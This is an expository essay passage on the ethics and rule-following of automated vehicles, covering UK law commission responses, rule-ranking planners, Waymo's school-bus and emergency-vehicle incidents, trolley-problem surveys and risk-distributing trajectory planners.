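In November 2018 the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, asked the public when an automated car should depart from the rules of the road. Their three "sample questions", according to Highways Magazine's *driverless car consultation sparks debate*, were whether such a car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or edge through pedestrians. Manufacturers, lawyers, insurers, campaigners and private individuals sent 178 responses to the wider consultation. The figures below come from the commissions' *Automated Vehicles* (2019).

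| Should an automated car ever... | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 expressly in favour (56%) |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 expressly in favour (52%) |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 in favour (37%) |
| exceed the limit within the tolerance police accept? | 123 | about 60 said never, and a similar number said sometimes |
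| edge through pedestrians, at some risk of injuring one who doesn't move? | 125 | about 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour, mostly with safeguards |

These people chose to respond, so the figures do not measure public opinion. Polls that respondents submitted suggest that people's answers depend on how they use the road. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists and found that 85 per cent would allow speeding within the tolerance in the interests of safety and 68 per cent would allow it to help traffic flow. In a much smaller poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80 per cent of those who answered, wanted automated cars never to mount the pavement.

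Most supporters of letting automated cars mount the pavement wanted them to have the same options as human drivers. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, replied that swerving would very rarely be the best course on a 30 mph street, and that the car might lose control on the kerb or fail to detect someone coming out of a garden. These are good reasons to forbid emergency swerves, but much weaker reasons to stop a car from climbing an empty kerb at walking pace to let an ambulance through.

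The dispute over speeding was partly about what the police tolerance means. British police guidelines set a tolerance of 10 per cent plus 2 miles an hour above the limit, or 35 in a 30 zone. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety argued that this margin exists because measuring equipment is imprecise and police concentrate on serious offenders, and that it does not permit speeding. Transport Systems Catapult feared that competing manufacturers would turn it into the new limit. A car at 35 miles an hour has 36 per cent more kinetic energy than one at 30.

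The infrastructure company Amey gave an example to support letting automated cars sometimes speed. A car is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry comes into view in its lane, and a short burst of speed would let it finish overtaking in time. The advisory council answered that engineers should program the car to avoid such situations. It also doubted that a manufacturer could escape liability for a collision after deliberately programming a car to break the law. The manufacturer would be deciding in advance for every car it runs, unlike a motorist who makes a single decision under pressure to speed up and escape danger.

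Edging through pedestrians provoked the strongest reactions, and one respondent called it a "crazy question". Charles Fox, a researcher behind the Sequential Chicken game, argued that a vehicle must pose a small but credible threat to make any progress. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting the car touch someone. Some opponents might accept a car that creeps forward but always stops short of contact, which was the condition set by the charity DeafblindUK. However, such a car would not pose the threat that Fox considers necessary.

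The commissions concluded that developers and regulators need to adapt the road rules together, but did not answer any of the three questions with a yes or no. They encouraged the government to consider setting up a forum, which could work on guidance on vague terms in legislation and additions to the Highway Code. This was reasonable given how divided the responses were, but it left developers to choose priorities for their software in the meantime.

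### Ranking the rules

People already treat some traffic rules as more important than others. The RAC Foundation, a research charity, reminded the commissions that drivers will go onto an empty pavement to avoid a child, or enter a bus lane to let an ambulance past. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) shows how engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy wrote such a ranking of rules into software.

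In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores every possible outcome. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. For a speed limit of 45 kilometres an hour, the score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. Ten seconds at 50 would then score 50 and two seconds at 60 would score 30, so a car that had to speed would choose the second. The planner can use these scores to break a rule as little as possible, which it could not do with a simple ban.

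Engineers then rank the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

x may break a rule more seriously than y only if x does better on a more important rule. When the rules form a single list, the planner compares the outcomes on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.

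The common planner design described earlier adds up weighted penalties instead of ranking rules. If the penalty is 60 points for crossing a line and one point for each second of delay, the planner will cross once it expects to wait more than a minute. A planner that ranks not crossing the line above avoiding delay will never cross just to save time. A regulator can therefore check that no amount of passenger convenience will outweigh a safety rule.

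In 2019, nuTonomy's system had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals. They ranked human safety first and regarded nearly every other priority as open to discussion. They wanted national or global regulations, written after public debate, to settle the rankings that affect safety and liability, so that engineers would not make those choices alone.

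### Crossing the line to pass a van

Suppose a van 2 metres wide has stopped against the kerb in a lane 4.5 metres wide. The automated car is also 2 metres wide, and its engineers want a gap of at least 1 metre between the vehicles. The car has four main options.

| Option | Stuck behind the van? | Shortfall in the gap | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | no | 0.5 m | 0 |
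| Cross the line by 0.5 m | no | 0 | 0.5 m |
| Cross the line by 1 m | no | 0 | 1 m |

Engineers might rank the rules in this order: avoid collisions, avoid getting stuck, keep the gap, stay in the lane. If the road is clear, the second rule eliminates waiting and the third eliminates squeezing past. Of the two remaining options, the lane rule favours crossing the line by half a metre. If staying in the lane ranked above keeping the gap, the car would squeeze past, half a metre from any courier at the van's side. Censi and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran their research car's planner with both orders.

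The ranking produces a worse result when another car is approaching. Crossing the line would then risk a collision, so the car can only wait or squeeze past. Because the rule against getting stuck ranks above the rule about keeping a gap, the car passes the courier at half a metre to save a few seconds. Most drivers would wait. Engineers could move the gap rule up, so that the car waits for the oncoming vehicle to pass and then crosses the line. But if parked cars on the other side of the street limited the gap to 90 centimetres, the car would wait until the van left, while a person would creep past.

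Engineers can fix both problems by changing the scores. They could require a smaller gap at walking pace, for example, and count the car as stuck only after half a minute. Each change makes the car behave more sensibly, but the engineers are then judging how to drive themselves, in advance and for streets they have never seen.

### Reasons that nobody ranked

Several respondents told the Law Commissions that nobody could write a complete code for automated cars. One member of the public thought that covering every eventuality was "a practical impossibility". The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that traffic law often excuses a driver who had "reasonable cause", and that applying this phrase involves very complicated decisions. Legislators use such phrases because they cannot list all the good reasons for breaking a rule. An engineer who ranks rules appears to need that list, which raises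 Dreyfus's objection to rules again.

Rulebooks partly answer this, because the engineer does not have to list exceptions. Ranking collision avoidance above lane markings already allows a car to cross a double line to avoid a fallen tree, a mattress or a runaway pram. Censi and colleagues also do not forbid any outcome outright, so the planner can still choose the least bad option when every option breaks a rule.

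A planner that ranks rules can only take account of what those rules measure. Without the rule about farm animals, it would have no reason to slow down for a nervous horse at the roadside, because passing the horse at the speed limit would break no other rule. Broader rules reduce this problem. The British company FiveAI proposed that a code should limit the risk of harming a pedestrian and let developers decide how to stay within that limit. Such a limit would cover dangers that nobody had listed, if the software could recognise them, but it would not lead a car to break a rule for some other purpose, such as obeying a police officer.

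The car can also stop and ask a person. This seems adequate for most rare cases, since waiting a minute behind an unusual obstacle does little harm. But the person has to answer correctly and the car has to be somewhere it can safely wait, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with both.

### The school-bus violations

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, when it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a folding arm. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo car driving round such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA later said the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, passed in front of it near students who were getting off, then turned left round it and drove past the stop arm on the other side.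 The agency opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October.

In November, the Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, reported 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing, according to The Straits Times. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. The Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, but the company declined because it believed recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

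Waymo gave its explanation in a 10 December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

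In rulebook terms, a minor rule against obstructing buses had outranked the rule to stay stopped. The prediction was also wrong, since a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave, but that error would have been harmless with the right ranking. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, after noticing more of these events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car to give priority to staying stopped for the bus. The company linked 12 police citations to the defect and knew of no collisions.

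The violations continued. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes each way and no barrier between directions. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

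The stopped Waymo sent its remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, only one of them a Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

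Two days later Austin's schools reported another incident, this time involving a bus on a special-needs route. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its investigation. The NTSB's preliminary account, published on 3 March, gives no reason for the assistant's mistake.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding against Waymo, and the public filing does not give the total number of incidents.

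Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations are issued only for violations that somebody sees. Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while Atlanta relied on witnesses.

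### A plain rule that a fleet keeps breaking

The school-bus rule contains hardly any vague words. Learner drivers have to know it, and nothing suggests that Waymo's engineers misunderstood it. The defect that led to the recall was instead in the ranking, and it appeared when engineers changed the prediction software. On 12 January the car stopped correctly, but a person then gave it the wrong answer about whether the rule applied.

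Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for years, the company either did not know or did not act. If the problem was new, Koopman adds, then millions of safe miles with older software had not predicted how the new version would behave around buses. Waymo's recall filing supports the second possibility, at least for the defect it describes. Developers therefore need to retest whether their cars follow important rules after each update, including updates that seem unrelated to those rules.

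Koopman also writes that he would expect a system that uses one trained network for the whole task to have trouble with rare situations and their special rules. The recall filing points to a different cause, a conflict involving a feature that engineers had deliberately included. But the filing doesn't explain the incidents after the update, so he may be right about some of those.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires violation rates, so the scene on East Oltorf Street can't show that people are worse, even though five other vehicles passed the bus and the Waymo at least stopped first. If driverless taxis made up one in 200 of the vehicles that met stopped buses and one in 20 of those that passed illegally, their violation rate would be about ten times the human one, even though people committed 95 per cent of the violations. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps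 ten times worse than that of human drivers, but he doesn't show the calculation, and Waymo has not published enough data to check it.

Koopman cites Austin's experience that only 2 per cent of drivers caught passing a bus do it again. Waymo's fleet repeated the offence many times, but it meets far more buses in a week than any one motorist does, so comparing the two is unfair to Waymo. It is fairer to compare what happens after a warning. A motorist who gets a ticket can resolve to stop next time, whereas Waymo had to find the cause in its software, and finding one cause did not remove the others.

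One reader replied to Koopman that nearly everyone commits minor traffic offences daily, and that some failures in rare cases may be acceptable if a fleet saves lives overall. This is a serious argument for keeping the cars on the road, but not for running them near schools during bus hours while Waymo was still working on the problem. Koopman suggests the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

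In its recall filing, Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a school bus. But detecting a child does not always prevent a collision. In the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo car detected a girl who had been hidden by an SUV and still hit her. A school bus hides more than that SUV did. Drivers who stay stopped for the bus protect children without having to react to them in time.

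### Police officers, ambulances and hand signals

Drivers generally have to obey a police officer who is directing traffic, even when the officer contradicts the traffic signals. To do this, an ADS must pick out the officer from the people nearby, estimate the position of the officer's arms from camera images, and classify the movement as stop, go or turn. It must also work out whether the officer is directing its car or the one beside it.

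A car that stops for a person who isn't an officer loses a little time, but one that runs a red light because somebody waved to a friend could kill someone. Engineers therefore have good reason to design the car to require more evidence before obeying a signal to go than a signal to stop. With that design, the car will sometimes fail to move when a real officer waves it on.

Emergency crews told an Austin council committee in April 2026 that automated cars usually obey traffic lights but had ignored officers directing traffic several times, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). The council called the meeting after a Waymo car blocked an ambulance.

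That happened early on 1 March 2026, after a gunman opened fire at a bar on West 6th Street. The Waymo car was responding to a rider's request, but the road near the pick-up point was blocked, so it began a U-turn. When an ambulance appeared during the turn, the car "briefly yielded", Waymo said in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Video showed the car sideways across the street. It inched forward without clearing the way, and an officer appeared to talk to the company through the car's speaker before driving it away, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*.

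KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reported that the ambulance had to look for another route, although an officer moved the self-driving car within two minutes of arriving. The head of the county's emergency medical service did not believe the delay had affected any patient. Other crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds, and more than 20 ambulances and other units responded.

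If Waymo's account is right, the car followed a rule in a way that defeated its purpose. Drivers yield to an ambulance so that it can get past, which usually means stopping at the side of the road, but a car that stops halfway through a U-turn blocks it. A rulebook could handle this case by scoring how much of the ambulance's path the car obstructs, instead of whether the car has stopped. Finishing the turn, reversing or climbing an empty kerb would then score better than staying put. Of those who answered the Law Commissions' question, 56 per cent would have permitted climbing the kerb.

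A similar case to Austin's occurred in Dallas, where body camera video shows a deputy constable driving an empty Waymo car out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). In July, NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews and demanded that the companies solve it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). New Texas regulations require operators to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). Waymo promised Austin that it would improve its emergency procedures.

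In both Austin and Dallas, an officer solved the problem by getting in and driving the car. That took the officer away from the emergency, and it would not have worked with Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

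## Choices about who bears the risk of harm

Engineers can rank human safety above every other rule, as nuTonomy's did, and still have to decide whose safety comes first when a car cannot protect everyone. Many people think no machine should make that decision. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An automated car will sometimes be unable to avoid harming someone, but able to choose whom it harms.
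2. Choosing whom to harm requires moral judgment.
3. Machines have no moral judgment.
4. Therefore humans must make these choices.

The conclusion could mean that a human should be driving, or that humans should decide in advance how the car will behave. A driver with one second to react does not weigh lives, so keeping her at the wheel would mostly replace the car's calculation with her reflex. Humans can make these decisions in advance and still let the car drive itself, and engineers already make some of them when they set the weights in the car's planning software. Some philosophers believe that nobody can exercise moral judgment in advance, and the argument counts against driverless cars only if they are right.

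### The trolley problem and six surveys

Premise 1 is modelled on a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where he will kill five workers or steer onto another where he will kill one. In surveys of such cases, about 90 per cent of people would sacrifice the one. Yet most people think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the tram, although this would also kill one person to save five. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the name "trolley problem" to the puzzle of explaining this difference. A common suggestion is that pushing the man uses his death as the means of saving the five, while the death of the worker on the track is a side effect of saving them.

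A self-driving car with failed brakes could endanger both five pedestrians and its own passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans what the car should do in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in total, each paid 25 cents. The scores below are medians on scales of about 100 points unless marked otherwise.

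| Survey | Participants | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral than killing the pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% average approval for saving one pedestrian, rising with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, with a family member imagined on board | likelihood of buying: 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
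| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among types of software | software that kills its passenger to save ten got 50 points for morality and 33 for purchase |
| 5 | 376 | Enforcing the sacrifice by law | average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | likelihood of buying: 21 with the law, 59 without it |

Participants wanted other people to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person gains by opting out of an arrangement that most people think is best. The usual remedy is a law, but they warn that a law could put people off automated cars, which would have prevented many ordinary crashes. The delay in adopting the cars could then cause more deaths than the law prevented.

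That warning is based on what people said about buying a product that did not exist. Bonnefon and colleagues describe the results as early opinions on a new public issue, which may change. Most driverless cars now on the road are also taxis, and the operator, not the passenger, chooses their software. The operator has a commercial reason to favour paying passengers. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz safety manager told the magazine *Car and Driver* that the company's automated cars would save the people inside first. Its parent company, Daimler, soon denied having any such policy.

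People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) describes experiments in which participants drove a virtual car and had to choose which of two lanes to steer into. They mostly spared the larger group. This is somewhat better evidence about driving than a questionnaire, but participants knew nobody would be hurt.

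### The Moral Machine

In 2016 Rahwan's group at MIT opened a website, the Moral Machine, that showed visitors pictures of a self-driving car about to crash and asked them which of two groups should die. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The site varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (*Nature*, 2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

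Because the site generated most of the scenes at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each characteristic separately. They compared how often visitors spared characters with and without it. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also strongly favoured humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preference for pedestrians over passengers was much weaker.

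Visitors from a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries gave less priority to the young, and more to people who obeyed the law, than visitors from elsewhere. Visitors from poorer countries were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

These answers probably don't show what people want from cars. The visitors chose to take part, and many were young, male and university-educated, a bias that a larger sample does not correct. They also had to choose between the two groups, so a person who thought age should be irrelevant had no way to say so. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked similar questions with a third option, treating both lives equally, and most people chose it. The visitors may therefore have favored the young only to break a tie when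 they had to choose.

Awad and colleagues argued that governments should know where a policy will clash with what people expect, even if experts have good reasons for the policy. They did not go as far as proposing that engineers copy the public's answers. Governments can use the data to see where such clashes are likely, as long as nobody treats an answer to a forced choice as a considered view.

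### Objections to trolley cases

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that a car's emergency differs from the tram driver's in several ways. The tram driver knows who will die on each track, whereas an ADS has only estimates. He also decides alone and on the spot, while engineers, companies and regulators settle a car's behaviour months earlier, with time to consult. The thought experiment also sets aside legal responsibility, which designers of real cars cannot do.

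Uncertainty can change which choice seems right. Suppose a motorcycle falls in front of an automated car, which can brake in its lane or swerve into a wall. Braking would leave the rider with a 30 per cent chance of dying, while swerving would give the passenger a 2 per cent chance (both figures are invented). The choice is then about how to distribute risk between them, rather than which of them dies. Many people who reject sacrificing one passenger for one rider might accept the swerve. Bonnefon and colleagues raised a similar example and acknowledged that their surveys had left out uncertainty.

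Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher, added in 2018 that real trolley cases would be very rare. In such a case, the car has too little control to avoid a collision but enough to determine whom it hits. That combination is unusual because tyres have limited grip, and swerving uses grip that the car needs for braking. A car that can steer to a chosen target can usually slow down a lot instead, which helps everyone in front of it. In the Cruise and Santa Monica crashes, the car could have protected the pedestrian by braking or slowing down earlier, without endangering anybody else.

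Himmelreich also thought that trolley cases encourage people to work out what is right in one crash, when society needs a policy that people with different moral views can accept. He preferred to study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, likewise wanted to replace trolley problems with risk management.

*Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a driverless car that kills a drunken man who trips and falls in front of it. If a human had been driving, people would have called it an accident, since nobody could have swerved in time. But people wrote the car's software in advance, with time to think, so they could have considered what it should do when someone falls into the road, even if they couldn't have foreseen the details of this fall.

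Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, defended trolley cases in 2020. He argued that thought experiments do not need to describe likely events, because their purpose is to isolate one moral consideration from the others. A physicist can likewise learn about gravity by imagining a surface without friction. If it matters in a trolley case whether the victim caused the danger, it probably also matters when the outcomes are uncertain. Engineers need to know which considerations matter before they can weigh them against each other.

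Keeling's defence explains convincingly what the cases are for, but it is less helpful for deciding how much each consideration should count. An engineer who knows that responsibility matters still does not know whether a jaywalker's safety should count for 99 per cent as much as anyone else's, or 50. The defence also does not support collecting millions of answers about exact combinations of victims. The objections therefore weaken the dramatic form of premise 1, but they do not show that cars can avoid moral choices.

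### The German rules of 2017

Germany's federal government appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, and the commission published 20 rules the following year. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property. Rule 8 covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission said such decisions depend too much on the actual situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. It added that a human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully but might not be culpable, and that a court's later judgment cannot readily be turned into instructions written in advance.

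Rule 9 affects software more directly. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also may not trade one victim off against another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

Rule 9 seems to allow what it also forbids, since a car that reduces injuries may do so by hitting one person instead of two. One way to reconcile the two parts is to look at when the choice is made. A policy of reducing injuries, set before anyone starts driving, lowers the risk for almost everybody, including the people it will eventually harm. Choosing an identified person to die for others is different, and has long been hard to justify under German law. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a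 law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people aboard. However, the distinction is hard to maintain in a car, because the software has to apply its general policy to the particular people its cameras detect.

The rule against considering age conflicts with the Moral Machine's results. Germany nevertheless wrote it into its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when a car cannot avoid endangering one person or another.

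Cars can still take age into account. German traffic law requires human drivers to slow down and be ready to brake for children and old people, because they are more likely to step out or less able to get away. An ADS can use a child's age to predict what she will do and slow down, which protects her without treating her life as worth more than an adult's.

### Risk in ordinary driving

A self-driving car distributes risk on every trip, even if it never meets a trolley case, because giving more room on one side leaves less on the other. Google received a patent in 2014 for software that positions a car within its lane. In one example, with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other, the software would keep closer to the small car. Many human drivers do the same, and it may well lower the total risk. But people in small cars then bear more risk because their vehicles are less dangerous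 to others.

Braking can shift risk too. When a Waymo car stopped for a pedestrian in Denver, it protected her but put the people behind it at risk of a rear-end collision, which then happened. Few people would say it should have kept going. But a planner that counted only the risk to the pedestrian would brake as hard for her at 50 metres as at 10, even though a gentler stop from 50 metres would keep her just as safe and put the people behind at less risk.

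These choices rarely feel like moral decisions because the probabilities involved are small. But a fleet repeats them, so a slight preference can affect many people. A European Commission expert group suggested in 2020 that dilemmas are only the extreme case of managing risk. On that view, premise 1 is too narrow, because the car is always choosing who bears some risk of harm, and premise 2 would mean that nearly every metre of driving requires moral judgment.

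### A planner that distributes risk

Some researchers have tried to put these choices into a planner explicitly. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one that they built at the Technical University of Munich, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their work in 2023. The planner generates many candidate paths, as in the common design. For each path and each road user it then calculates

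risk = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst. A neural network forecasts other people's movements, and the uncertainty in its forecast supplies p. The risk changes as the car moves along the path, and the planner keeps the highest value for each person.

To estimate H, the planner first works out how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A, hit by B, this is

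Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a car of 1,800 kilograms at 13 metres a second hits a cyclist ahead who is doing 5 metres a second and weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle. The difference in speed is 8 metres a second. The cyclist's speed changes by about 7.6 metres a second, and the car's by only 0.4. A formula fitted to American crash records converts that change, together with the part of the vehicle involved, into the probability of a serious injury. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

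Geisslinger and colleagues left out age, sex and other personal characteristics, in line with the German rules. They also declined to rank death against a lifelong disability. More detailed estimates of harm could leave people worse off for taking precautions. A University of Colorado philosophy handout gives the example of a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. To minimise harm, the car would have to hit the rider with the helmet.

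Before comparing costs, the planner sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. It may use such a path only when no better kind is available. For instance, it will follow a cyclist instead of overtaking if the overtaking path is above the limit, however long the passengers have to wait. Among acceptable paths, the planner adds the cost of risk to costs for comfort and delay. If none is acceptable, it considers only risk. The risk cost is

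J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

| Term | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | average risk per road user | the smallest total risk |
| J_E | average difference in risk between pairs of road users | similar risks for everybody |
| J_M | greatest harm that any road user could suffer, whatever its probability | protecting the worst-off |
| J_R | risk to people who are responsible for the danger | counting their risk for less |

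Somebody has to choose each weight w. Geisslinger and colleagues shrink J_M by raising it to a power of at least 1, because otherwise a very unlikely but severe injury could dominate the sum.

The responsibility term deserves more suspicion than the others. If a pedestrian runs into the road illegally, the planner assigns her a responsibility value between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.5 would halve the weight of her risk in the total. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this would discourage people from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop, which was Millard-Ball's worry. But the discount cannot deter people who have never heard of it, or a child who forgets to look. The planner does not take age into account, so it would apply the same discount to a nine-year-old as to an adult who was showing off. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software will often be unable to tell a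 careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. They do give drivers a small share of responsibility in every case, because motor vehicles bring most of the danger to the road.

### One cyclist and two people in an oncoming car

In this invented example, the choice of path depends on how the risks to different people are weighted. An empty driverless taxi is about to overtake a cyclist while a car with two people in it approaches. Path A stays close to the cyclist, giving her a 10 in a million risk of death and the people in the car none. Path B leaves her more room, but gives her and each of the two people in the car a 4 in a million risk of death.

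| | Cyclist | Each person in the car | Total | Worst individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Path B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Minimising the total risk favours path A, but minimising the highest risk to any one person favours path B. If a fleet made this manoeuvre a million times, path A would kill about ten people, all cyclists. Path B would kill about 12 people, four of them cyclists and eight in cars.

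Someone who cycles on some days and drives on others, and who could be any of the three people, would be safer if every taxi took path A, which is a good argument for minimising the total risk. But many people never cycle and others can't afford a car, so the risks do not even out over a lifetime. A cyclist could reasonably object that under path A she bears all the danger of a manoeuvre that benefits only the taxi company. Measuring the risks further would not settle this disagreement.

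In the Munich formula, the average risk is 3.3 for path A and 4 for path B (in millionths). The average difference between pairs is 6.7 for A and 0 for B. The third term doesn't affect the choice if the worst injury would be equally severe on both paths, and the fourth doesn't if nobody is to blame. With equal weights, path A scores 10 and path B scores 4, so the planner picks B, which has the lower score. It would pick A only if the weight on equality were less than a tenth of the weight on total risk.

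Suppose there is also a path C, which puts 4 in a million on the cyclist and nothing on the people in the car. It is better than B, since two people are safer and nobody is worse off. Yet its average risk is 1.3 and its average difference is 2.7, so its cost is 4, the same as B's. If the formula gave equality any more weight, it would rank B above C, endangering two people for no one's benefit. Political philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Engineers who notice the problem could avoid it by removing any path that is worse for someone and better for nobody before they apply the formula.

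The result also depends on whether the software counts vehicles or the people in them. The formula assigns one risk to each road user and treats a vehicle as a single road user. The oncoming car then adds 4 to path B's total instead of 8, which lowers the total to 8 and makes B better on that measure as well. Counting people would be fairer, but cameras can't reliably show how many are in an oncoming car, and a bus might hold one person or 60.

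Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that considered only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same under their planner as under the selfish one, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists was considerably lower. This suggests that protecting pedestrians and cyclists may add little risk for passengers.

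In simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. Because the simulated road users did not react to the car, the tests left out the responsibility term. The tests therefore show that software can distribute estimated risk differently, but they provide weaker evidence that fewer people get hurt as a result.

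Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a consensus among road users, and suggest that countries or even individuals might choose different ones. Individual choice would bring back the problem in Bonnefon's surveys. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal ethics settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone picks the setting that protects themselves and ends up less safe. Common weights, set in public, would avoid that, provided people can express moral judgment as weights at all.

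### Whether anyone can codify moral judgment

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, deny this. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but their first objection would apply to any machine that makes moral decisions:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if somebody can codify it, which means reducing it to a complete set of principles.
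2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

They defend the second premise with a tradition in moral philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and held that a fact which is a reason for an action in one case may be a reason against it in another. For example, a driver can usually be less cautious if a teenager at the kerb has seen her car. But if he is about to run across for a dare, his having seen it is a reason to slow down.

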